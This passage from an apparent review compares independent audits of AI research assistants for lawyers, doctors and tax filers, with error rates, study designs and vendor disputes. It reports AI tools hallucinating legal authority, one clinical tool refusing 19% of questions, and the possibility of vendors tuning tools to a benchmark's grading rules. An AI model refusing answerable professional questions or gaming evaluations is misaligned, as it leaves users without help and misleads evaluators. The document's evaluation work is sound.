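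Some errors were basic. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. According to another, about property in the online game *Second Life*, a court had recognized players' rights, but the court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued.

One answer that was wrong when the researchers tested the tools would now be correct. They asked whether the law can bar someone under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun in states covered by the Fifth Circuit. Ask Practical Law AI answered yes. That was wrong in the spring of 2024 because the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban, as the article cited by the tool said. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit that June in *United States v. Rahimi*, which made the answer correct and shows why answer keys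 need to be checked before old legal questions are reused.

The tools rarely agreed with a user's mistake. Lexis+ AI, for example, corrected an outdated premise about the deadline for certain whistleblower lawsuits and cited the amended statute. The researchers found that both main products often gave high-quality answers, and they recommend using these products as a first step in research but not as the final authority.

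### The objections

Thomson Reuters objected mainly that some of the questions were ones customers rarely or never ask, though Dahn conceded in the company's reply that the product could be more explicit about its limits. Magesh and colleagues answered that they chose hard questions because lawyers need research most for those. The unusual questions do not explain the hallucination rates. The oddest ones, about a fictional judge and the theft of sunlight, belong to the false-premise group, and the requests for plain facts might also seem strange to a product manager. Without these two groups, the hallucination rate rises from 17% to 19% for Lexis+ AI and from 33% to 37% for Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool also hallucinated on 12 of the 30 questions that asked for an established rule or a well-known doctrine, and lawyers surely ask those. Dahn may still be right that his customers' questions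 are easier on average.

LexisNexis objected that the researchers had tested an old version of Lexis+ AI, and they agree that their results do not apply to its successor. The objection was fair in 2024 for Lexis+ AI but did not apply to Westlaw's tool. It now applies to both, so neither 17% nor 33% can be taken as a current error rate. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises the same caution because the study predates both Protégé, LexisNexis's newer assistant, and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. However, the age of the figures is not evidence that the products have improved.

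The complaint that the definition of hallucination was too broad is partly a dispute about words, since a lawyer who cites *Robers* for the opposite of its holding is in trouble whatever the error is called. The strictest rule, on citation format, applied to only ten questions. Without them, the hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI stays at 17% and the rate for Westlaw's tool falls from 33% to 32%. The researchers concede that a source's support can be a matter of degree, and that an overruled case may still help a lawyer get started.

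The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than the rest of the study. The researchers included GPT-4 partly because Westlaw's tool appeared to run on it, so comparing them gave some idea of what the legal software added. But a lawyer choosing between products could have used a chatbot that searches the web. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 not to "hedge unless absolutely necessary," which probably made it express uncertainty less often and may have turned some refusals into hallucinations. The finding that legal tools hallucinate less than GPT-4 therefore applies only to this setup, but the legal tools' own error rates do not depend on the comparison.

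The researchers also reworded 15 questions slightly after registering them, mostly to make clear that a question was about a federal court. Leaving those questions out lowers the hallucination rates by one or two points for the legal tools and by four for GPT-4.

### The Vals AI study

Vals AI wanted questions that resemble ordinary law firm work, so firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss contributed 200 questions about US law. Each came with a reference answer and the sources that a good response should cite. Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT answered the questions, as did lawyers at a US firm who could use any resource except generative AI.

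At least two graders scored each response. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, "authoritativeness," meaning relevant and valid sources, for 40%, and whether a lawyer could share the response with a colleague or client unchanged for 10%.

All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Counsel Stack came first on every criterion. On accuracy, LawNext lists Counsel Stack at 81%, Alexi and ChatGPT at 80%, Midpage at 79% and the lawyers at 71%. The accuracy scores appear to exclude questions that a product could not answer, but no product had more than 11 of those.

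The legal products' databases helped them with sources but did not make them more accurate than ChatGPT. The legal products averaged 76% on sources and ChatGPT scored 70%, a difference of about two and a half points in the overall score because sources counted for 40% of it. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that needed the latest information, because it searches the web by default while legal products often search only their own databases.

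Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and only ChatGPT's score did not fall. On the one question that required a survey of all 50 states, Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi summarized a secondary source. The lawyers and ChatGPT got the substance right but cited only a few public sources.

Another difficult question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer named Colorado, Maryland and New York, and noted that Colorado's program would end on 1 July 2025. None of the legal products found Colorado's law. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force in July but cited only an article. The lawyers scored 55%.

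LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both sell AI features that survey state law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a study of such surveys, quotes Westlaw's promise to compare statutes from all states "with one easy search" and LexisNexis's claim to finish in minutes what used to take weeks. Vals AI tested neither feature, and it expects a dedicated survey feature to work much better than asking a plain question. Vals AI's results are still a good reason to test both claims early.

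### Why these scores look better than Stanford's

The grading was much gentler than at Stanford, where graders failed every answer containing a false statement. An answer that reached the right conclusion but contained minor errors got two of the three points for accuracy, and one with serious errors could still get one point. If 60% of a tool's answers get three points, 25% get two, 10% get one and 5% get none, its accuracy score is 80%, although 40% of its answers contain an error or leave something out.

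The questions were also easier to search for because each told the product where to look, with an instruction such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals AI concedes that this may not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources. In the Stanford audit, inapplicable authority, including law from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool.

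The products were also more than a year newer, and vendors could withdraw before publication, which tends to raise the published scores. No one can say how much each difference contributed, because the two studies shared no questions, grading scale or legal product. The best way to find out would be to test the current tools on the half of the Stanford questions that the researchers kept private and grade the answers by the original rules.

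### What a lawyer baseline adds

The Stanford audit did not include human lawyers, so it cannot show whether a 17% hallucination rate is worse than what a client would otherwise get. Vals AI's study suggests that lawyers working without AI also make many mistakes. According to LawNext, they averaged about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products took seconds or minutes.

The lawyers scored lower partly because their answers were brief. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations. The lawyers gave a short answer that skipped the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions at length and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers did better than the AI products when a question depended on knowing how lawyers talk. A question about a "sponsor" selling through an "unlicensed broker" in California concerned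 securities, and the lawyers scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they took it for a question about real estate.

The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero, which Vals AI gave for answers that were substantively wrong or missing. Some of the products' zeros presumably came from technical failures. Even so, a client may prefer a lawyer whose answers are often incomplete to a product that is usually thorough but occasionally completely wrong, and the average score doesn't show this difference.

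Vals AI's published margins do not match its overall scores. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. These margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the overall scores are only 5 to 9 points apart. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, for example from the best AI answer to each question. Either way, 31 points is not the typical gap between AI and a lawyer.

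Neither study tested lawyers working with these tools, though vendors expect customers to work that way. Dahn defended Westlaw in 2024 by saying that lawyers who check the sources will catch most errors. A study could test this by giving some lawyers the tool and others only traditional research, then grading the work each group would have sent to a client.

### Tests of the current products

Apart from work on 50-state surveys, there appears to be no published independent audit of Lexis+ with Protégé or the current CoCounsel Legal. There also appears to be none of Harvey's legal research, and its scores in Vals AI's first study were for other tasks. *From Process to Evidence* (July 2026), a review, found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that existing studies all measure different things.

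Law librarians have made smaller comparisons. In February 2025, three of them told the Southern California Association of Law Libraries how Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI handled three research scenarios. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reports that all three answered basic questions competently but had different strengths and were occasionally inconsistent. Three scenarios can show how a product tends to behave, but they are too few to estimate an error rate, and the products have changed since.

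One user's account suggests that the kinds of errors found in the Stanford audit did not disappear quickly. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one participant said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed for them, and gave the example of a question about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. This is the same kind of error as the one about *Robers*, though the participant's experience may partly reflect older versions of the tools.

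Thomson Reuters does its own testing of its newer product, CoCounsel's Deep Research feature. According to the company's *From authority to insight*, specialists grade the feature's output against model answers. This may well be careful work, but no outsiders took part.

### Errors that reached the courts

Court cases offer some evidence about newer versions. On 3 April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel cited real authorities but contained "false quotations and misleading legal arguments." It also found that the lawyer had failed to verify the AI's output. According to LLRX, the staff seem to have used CoCounsel after August 2025, so this was probably the current generation of the product. Such errors would not count as hallucinations under Dahn's narrow definition, because the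 brief cited no invented cases.

The judges' opinion shows that a brief prepared with a specialized tool can reach a federal appeals court with false quotations in it. The judges were ruling on the lawyer's duties and did not measure how often CoCounsel gets a quotation wrong.

The evidence against professional tools is weaker in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California. In May 2025, the court-appointed special master, a retired magistrate judge, found that about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist. He ordered the plaintiff's law firms to pay about $31,100. One of the firms' lawyers said he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to outline the brief. The ruling did not determine which of the three had invented the cases, and it may have been Gemini, a general-purpose model, rather than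 either of the legal tools.

Lawyers facing sanctions also have an obvious reason to blame the software, as did the attorney who quoted LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" paragraph in his defense.

In October 2025, Vals AI reported more than 370 court submissions worldwide with AI-generated false citations or incorrect legal analysis. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* reports more than 400 fabricated citations, largely from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. This fits legal vendors' claim that their tools rarely invent cases. But nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with each kind of tool, so the counts cannot be turned into error rates. The counts also favor the legal tools, because opposing lawyers notice an invented case as soon as a search fails to find it, but notice a misdescribed real case only by reading it.

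## What audits of clinical tools found

In the summer of 2026, three research teams compared specialized medical tools with general-purpose models and got conflicting results. Vishwanath and colleagues, at New York University's hospital system, found that the general-purpose models performed better. Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence performed better, in a study the company helped run. A team led by physicians at Stanford and Harvard found that four specialized tools left patients exposed to severe harm less often than any of the 20 general-purpose models it tested.

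Many doctors use these tools, though only the companies know how many. *OpenEvidence Assessment* (Paragi, 2026) repeats OpenEvidence's report that more than 40% of American physicians use its tool daily. Vishwanath and colleagues cited a similar figure in their first draft but removed it after a referee objected to presenting company claims as fact.

### General-purpose models ahead on a hospital's questions

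In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench, and 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a hospital's own GPT service during routine care.

The team scored the exam answers against a key and had three language models grade the HealthBench answers against a rubric. For the hospital questions, it added a sixth system, the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results. Three doctors from a group of 12 marked each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

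The general-purpose models did better on all three sets, as the health news site STAT reported (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). The hospital questions are the best evidence because no model could have seen them in training. The table gives the doctors' average marks. Doctors could also comment on answers they had marked 1 or 2 for at least one quality. The team sorted the complaints in those comments into categories for the journal's *Peer Review File*, and the table's other columns count them.

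| System (February 2026) | Average mark out of 4 | Something missing | Disorganized | False or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 23 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 27 | 13 | 6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

The bottom three systems scored too close together to rank, so the two products for doctors did about as well as a search engine's free feature. An individual subscription that includes UpToDate Expert AI costs about $699 a year. OpenEvidence is free to American clinicians and earns money from advertising.

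In their comments, doctors complained far more often about missing content than about false statements. OpenEvidence drew as many complaints about missing content as the three general-purpose models combined. The comments are a rough guide, since they were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards.

OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is a simple average of the four qualities, its other three scores averaged about 3.37, so clarity probably explains only part of the gap.

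UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, Google's AI Overview 6% and the other systems 1% to 3%. A refusal can't mislead anyone, and it may be the right response when a tool's reference work doesn't cover the question. But the doctor still needs an answer and may then ask a general chatbot.

The doctors also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and the six systems did not differ significantly on either. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because the test had only 100 questions. By the usual sample-size formula, it takes about 370 questions per tool to distinguish one that gives harmful answers 2% of the time from one that gives them 6% of the time.

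### OpenEvidence ahead on its own users' questions

According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached Feng and colleagues three days after the New York University paper appeared, and they posted their results less than two weeks later. The questions came from the company's logs for 7 to 14 June, and between 16 and 21 June the company emailed the doctors who would grade the answers.

The researchers compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions. Specialists chose the better of two answers on five qualities. The table covers comparisons in which doctors saw the text without citations. It gives each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

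| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of verifying | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

Doctors called OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and they saw no difference in the other 40%. When the researchers counted only answers that a doctor called "much better," OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 25 points to 10.

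OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey, paid the graders and worked out the data collection plan with two of the researchers. The researchers have no affiliation with the company and wrote the analysis plan themselves. The study is more independent than a company's own test but only partly meets the standard of an independent audit.

Of the 149 graders, 78 had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among these doctors and by 23 points among those who had never had an account. Familiarity therefore seems to have helped OpenEvidence, perhaps because its users are accustomed to its writing style, but it can't explain the whole lead.

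The low response rate is harder to correct for. Only 1.2% of the doctors whom OpenEvidence emailed finished the evaluation, and those who dislike AI tools or the company may have ignored the email. Comparing users with non-users doesn't remove this bias, because the non-users also chose to answer a survey from OpenEvidence.

### Severe harm, mostly from omissions

The test that Doximity advertises, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), measures what could happen to a patient if a doctor followed the AI's advice and did nothing else. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *First, do NOHARM*, and the results here come from their July 2026 revision.

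The researchers built the test in four steps:

1. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians selected and disguised 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.
2. For each case, specialists approved ten variants with changed details that should not affect the advice. This makes 1,100 tasks.
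3. Eight language models proposed both good and bad actions for each case, and physicians condensed these to 4,249 actions in total, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.
4. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

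Two Google models then matched each system's answer to the list of actions, and they agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the graders found no errors in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, called it reasonable to go ahead with the next infusion at a slower rate, with drugs to prevent a reaction.

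Palmer reports that the four specialized tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health, made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. The rate for the 20 general-purpose models was 8.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Recommending nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst model's rate, 24.6%, was about a third lower, and the best specialized tool's rate was more than 90% lower. The 24.6% figure is not typical of the newest models, because the researchers included earlier ones to track progress over time.

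The differences among the four specialized tools were not statistically significant. The test is smaller than it looks, because a system that fails on one version of a case tends to fail on the others. If *ρ* is the correlation between versions of the same case, the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as

1,100 / (1 + 10*ρ*)

unrelated cases. Wu and colleagues put *ρ* between 0.5 and 0.85, which gives roughly 115 to 185 cases. That is too few to rank tools whose rates are 3% and 5%.

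The rates do not predict how often patients will come to harm. The automatic graders often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. The physicians who rated the actions worked mostly at academic hospitals and the study used puzzling outpatient cases, so the results may not apply to emergencies or routine visits.

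General-purpose models did better when the prompt asked for complete recommendations, while the specialized tools did worse, probably because their makers have already written detailed instructions for them. The specialized tools still outperformed the general-purpose models with all three kinds of prompt.

### How the companies came to take part in NOHARM

At first, the companies behind the best-known clinical tools did not offer the NOHARM team API access, according to Palmer. The researchers typed 100 cases into the products by hand and showed each company its own results. On 16 June, four days after the New York University study appeared, they published a preprint with their code, some sample cases and the grading rules. Companies that had still not given API access then granted it.

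Jonathan Chen of Stanford, one of the senior researchers, said they wanted to show "we're not trying to trick or catch anybody," Palmer reports. UpToDate's tool does not appear in the results. A spokesperson for its owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, said the company carefully evaluates research requests for API access.

Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases early, which gave vendors a chance to prepare, and kept the rest private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they gave one model the public answers and trained another on them. Both models got nearly perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the products showed this pattern.

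That check can detect a system that has memorized answers. It would probably not detect a vendor that read the grading rules and set its software to list more tests and follow-up steps, since this would raise scores on public and private cases alike. There is no evidence that any vendor did so, and longer checklists might help patients. But a tool tuned this way could look safer on NOHARM than it is elsewhere.

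Grants from Stanford, the US government and private foundations funded the work. Senior researchers Ethan Goh and Adam Rodman disclosed consulting for Google and Google DeepMind. David Wu, one of the two lead authors, disclosed paid consulting for Google DeepMind, Meta and two smaller companies. None of the researchers reported payments from the makers of the four specialized tools. If anything, their ties to Google and Meta would give them a reason to favor general-purpose models, but the specialized tools still performed better.

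### Doctors working with an assistant

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial with 101 practicing physicians. Neither of the legal studies tested professionals working with AI. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases. They were allowed ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and whatever they liked for the other two. The order varied, and the same automatic graders scored the plans.

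The main score combined two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of the recommended actions that the experts considered appropriate, and recall (*R*) is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one and three times the weight of a moderate one. The score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

so a plan has to do well on both to score highly.

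Doctors scored higher with GPT-5.4 or a free choice of tools than without AI, but still below the leading models working alone. In many cases, doctors left appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4 out of their plans. The researchers calculated that if doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have outscored both the original plans and GPT-5.4's own answers.

This seems to weaken the usual assurance that a professional will check the output, at least for omissions, because a doctor can notice a strange recommendation more easily than a missing one. In this trial, doctors discarded good advice even when the model supplied it.

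Doctors may have scored lower partly because a busy doctor who writes a short plan loses points for every unstated step. The trial recruited through social media and academic mailing lists and tested a general-purpose model, so it doesn't show how much doctors would gain from OpenEvidence or Doximity Ask. In the part where doctors chose their own tools, only some tools were associated with better scores, and better doctors may have chosen different tools than weaker ones did.

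### Objections to the New York University study

OpenEvidence responded to the *Nature Medicine* paper with a social media campaign and a letter to the journal that called for a retraction and a public apology. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports the company's accusations and the researchers' reply.

The company's main scientific objection was contamination. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the study compared models trained on the test questions and answers with one whose makers had chosen to exclude that material. This is a reasonable complaint about the two public question sets, and the referees had already raised it, but it doesn't apply to the hospital questions.

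OpenEvidence has been inconsistent about MedQA. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on the test, as the company introduced three new models for clinicians. If leaked answers make MedQA a bad way to rank OpenEvidence against its competitors, they also make a perfect score weak evidence of Darwin's quality.

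OpenEvidence also alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest." It claimed that the researchers had asked for API access to power the hospital's competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that his team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests under the rules of the journal and the university. The journal received the paper on 1 December 2025, so a refusal after that date could not have motivated it.

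The graders did not know which system wrote which answer, so a biased research team would have had trouble influencing their marks, but it could have influenced the choice of questions. The researchers say they sampled the 100 questions from the hospital's records, but they published only examples and the grading rubric. OpenEvidence complained about this lack of transparency, and UpToDate called the sample "limited" and "non-reproducible." This seems the strongest of the companies' objections, since outsiders can't check whether the questions favored any system.

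Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer in a separate point about HealthBench that language models used as graders "tend to reward family resemblance." The tests of LLM judges on the Real-POCQi questions support his claim.

Two outside experts who spoke to Spichak, Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, found the hospital questions the most convincing part of the study. Rodman also helped lead NOHARM. Ghassemi thought the doctors' marks may have favored general-purpose models because those models write more fluently.

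### The referees' criticisms

The journal's referees had raised many of the same points before publication, according to the *Peer Review File*. In response, the team added the hospital questions and dropped its statistical comparison of the two groups of systems, because two tools and three models were too few to generalize from. It also softened its claim that broad training may matter more than medical tuning by adding the words "for particular tasks."

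One referee objected that the team had typed its questions into the specialized tools' websites but sent them to the general-purpose models through an API. Websites add hidden instructions and may cut answers short. The team replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. The referee then suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The team declined because doctors have to read whatever format a product gives them, so a confusing layout is a real fault. That is a good argument for measuring clarity, but the study therefore compared finished products and can't show whether the models or databases inside them are worse.

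In their last reply, the researchers disclosed another weakness. They had collected some of the clinical tools' answers to the exam and HealthBench questions between September and November 2025. For the revised paper, they tested newer general-purpose models in February 2026 but seem to have retested the clinical tools only on the hospital questions. The general-purpose models compared on the exam and HealthBench questions therefore had several more months of development. All the answers to the hospital questions date from February.

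The referee also asked about citation quality, which the team acknowledged it had not measured. Sources are the main reason to buy a specialized tool, and OpenEvidence and UpToDate might have done better on citations.

### Why the results differ

| | New York University | Real-POCQi | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the real cases | Users of a hospital's GPT service | Users of OpenEvidence | Doctors writing to specialists at Stanford |
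| Grading | 12 doctors marked each answer alone | 149 specialists compared two answers | Google models checked answers against specialists' ratings |
| Access to the specialized tools | Website | API | API |
| Specialized tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS, Glass Health |
| Ahead | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence | Specialized tools |

The first two studies each took their questions from users of one of the tools being compared, and doctors may take different questions to different tools. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model.

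Oermann told Palmer that his hospital's questions were short, while the ones from OpenEvidence were far longer. That may be true of the full set, but Feng and colleagues print 20 questions chosen at random, and none is longer than a sentence. One asks what size separates a lung nodule from a mass.

The two teams also got opposite results on questions from HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement. They used different samples and different versions of most of the products. Language models scored the answers in the first study, while doctors chose between answers in the second.

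Doctors graded answers to the real questions in both studies but did not rate all the same qualities. The New York University doctors gave OpenEvidence its worst marks for clarity, which the other study's doctors did not rate. In the other study, its biggest lead was on source quality, which the New York University doctors did not rate. The two groups disagreed on completeness. Doctors in one study complained more about omissions by OpenEvidence than by any other system, while those in the other preferred it on completeness by 31 points.

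Newer general-purpose models can't explain the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies, and it scored highest in the first but clearly below OpenEvidence in the second. The second study also used newer versions of GPT and Claude, which should have lowered OpenEvidence's relative standing. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but the company gave no version number, so outsiders can't tell.

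How the teams accessed the product may matter as much. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical tools both by hand and through an API, and each time the answers collected by hand scored lower. The two rounds were weeks apart, so updates could explain some of the difference. One company said it was in the middle of an update and asked for a repeat, and the researchers published both results. But if websites generally give worse answers than APIs, the New York University study understated what OpenEvidence's software can do, and the other two may overstate what doctors get from the website.

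NOHARM is the best evidence of the three on whether specialized tools are safer, because its cases did not come from any product's users and vendors did not have access to the private ones. The automatic graders came from Google, and other general-purpose models had proposed the actions on the list, which should have favored general-purpose models. However, the test covers only tools whose makers agreed to API access. It also rewards complete plans for difficult cases, so it is weaker evidence about quick questions on drug doses.

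The three studies give a hospital less basis for choosing a product than their headlines suggest. Specialized tools probably leave out fewer important steps than general-purpose models when a doctor wants a full plan, but it is uncertain whether they answer short questions better. No one has yet shown that one leading clinical tool is safer than another. All three studies predate the models that OpenEvidence released in September.

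Because Feng and colleagues released their data, another team could test how much the grading affects the results. A new group of doctors could mark the same OpenEvidence, GPT, Gemini and Claude answers one at a time for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, as the New York University doctors did. The reverse test would require the New York University team to release its 100 questions.

### Citations and smaller studies

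None of the three studies checked whether the sources the clinical tools cited supported the claims in their answers. In the Stanford legal audit, this check uncovered many of the most serious errors.

The closest thing to a citation audit in medicine covers only whether the sources exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned, an average of 33 per answer. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from influential journals.

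By the rule of three, finding no invented references among 4,979 citations would put the rate of invention below about 0.06%. The true limit is somewhat higher because references in the same answer are not independent. This is strong evidence for the claim that a tool invents no sources, at least for prompts like these.

Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references support the claims they are cited for. With 33 references per answer, doctors are unlikely to check more than a few. According to Palmer, in July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give an answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. A high grade for strong studies would not help a doctor if the answer misstated their findings.

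Earlier studies of OpenEvidence were mostly small. A systematic review of eleven of them found the quality of several hard to judge, because the papers did not report whether the graders were blinded or how the researchers had chosen the questions. A pilot study posted as a medRxiv preprint in November 2025 reportedly found that OpenEvidence answered only about 34% of complex subspecialty cases correctly. Scores on everyday questions may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on the hardest cases, but one pilot study is not enough to estimate the error rate on those cases.

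None of this research followed patients. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Nadler, who dismisses most benchmarks, wants researchers to compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths at health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Goh told Palmer that such a study is possible but would have to account for many other differences between the hospitals. A randomized trial would deal with those differences, but Chen warned that the technology changes faster than researchers can complete such trials.

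## What tests of tax tools found

Outsiders have tested tax tools far less than legal or clinical ones. The best-known test of a commercial product appeared in a newspaper column in March 2024. There appears to be no published independent audit of any tax assistant for consumers or accountants.

### Sixteen questions in 2024

*Washington Post* technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked the chatbots in two popular tax filing programs, TurboTax's Intuit Assist and H&R Block's AI Tax Assist, 16 questions. Tax professionals at the wealth management firm EP Wealth helped him judge the answers. Al-Sibai reports in *TurboTax Adds AI That Gives Horribly Wrong Answers to Tax Questions* that TurboTax's assistant failed on more than half of the questions and H&R Block's on 30%.

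Al-Sibai calls all of these answers wrong, but Steinhardt (2024), in *Tech Columnist*, a summary for New York's society of accountants, describes them as unhelpful or wrong. TurboTax's assistant tended to go off topic. When Fowler asked about tax credits for a new air conditioner, it gave him information about educational expenses, according to Accounting Today's *Intuit, H&R Block tax AIs critiqued on accuracy*. H&R Block's assistant stayed on topic more often but was more likely to make things up, so its errors may be more dangerous even though it failed less often.

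One question was where a California family's daughter should file taxes while attending college in Arizona. H&R Block's assistant told Fowler that she had to file in both states. TurboTax's gave general information about renters' credits, filing extensions and the definition of a full-time student. She has to file in Arizona only if she earns income there. H&R Block's answer could therefore be right for a student with a campus job in Arizona, but the assistant should have asked whether she had a job.

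Another question was whether the wash-sale rule applies to cryptocurrency. Under this rule, an investor who sells shares at a loss and buys them back within 30 days can't deduct the loss right away. The rule covers stocks and securities, and the Internal Revenue Service treats cryptocurrency as property, so the rule did not apply to it in 2024. Someone who bought a coin for $5,000, sold it for $3,000 and bought it back the next day could still claim the $2,000 loss on that year's return.

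H&R Block's assistant got this wrong, though the reports differ on how. Accounting Today reports that the assistant said the rule applied, while Al-Sibai reports that it said the IRS had issued no guidance. Either answer could lead a customer to give up a legitimate deduction.

### The companies' replies and the retest

H&R Block told Fowler that his questions lacked "specificity and clarity." The company said its own experts got more accurate responses when they reworded the questions or asked them during the program's guided interview. That may be true, but the experts knew the right answers and, unlike a customer who needs to ask, could tell when the wording had worked. The company also said that its monitoring of customer conversations did not suggest a significant number of wrong answers. Such monitoring can easily miss customers who believed a wrong answer and went on with their return.

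Intuit said much the same about its customers, but it also said its assistant had been searching an older self-help system first, which fits the off-topic replies. After Intuit changed the order to put a more advanced search first, Fowler tested the assistant again. He got "many more correct, straightforward answers," but a quarter of the replies still contained irrelevant information.

Temple University also tried both assistants that spring. Subodha Kumar, who runs a business analytics center there, said in Marketplace's *Filing your taxes this year may include more AI* (2024) that the assistants sometimes gave irrelevant information and couldn't answer complex questions. The article gives no figures, so it supports Fowler's findings only in a general way.

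With only 16 questions, the margins of error are very wide. If TurboTax's assistant failed on 9, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 33% to 77%. Five failures (31%) for H&R Block's assistant give an interval of about 14% to 56%. The test therefore can't show that either product was better. It also can't give a failure rate for everyday use, because Fowler chose the questions himself and they were harder than questions like where to enter a bank account number.

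But 16 questions can be enough to refute a strong claim. A tool that got 5% of such questions wrong would miss five or more out of 16 less than once in a thousand tests.

### The Taxpayer Advocate's warning

In June 2024 Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, warned the public about these assistants. She leads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and represents their interests. The office's post, *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, says that taxpayers "should not solely rely on AI-generated tax advice" and remain responsible for what they report on their returns. The post relies on Fowler's test and reports no new testing. The version updated in January 2026 still cites his 16 questions, which suggests that little new evidence has appeared since.

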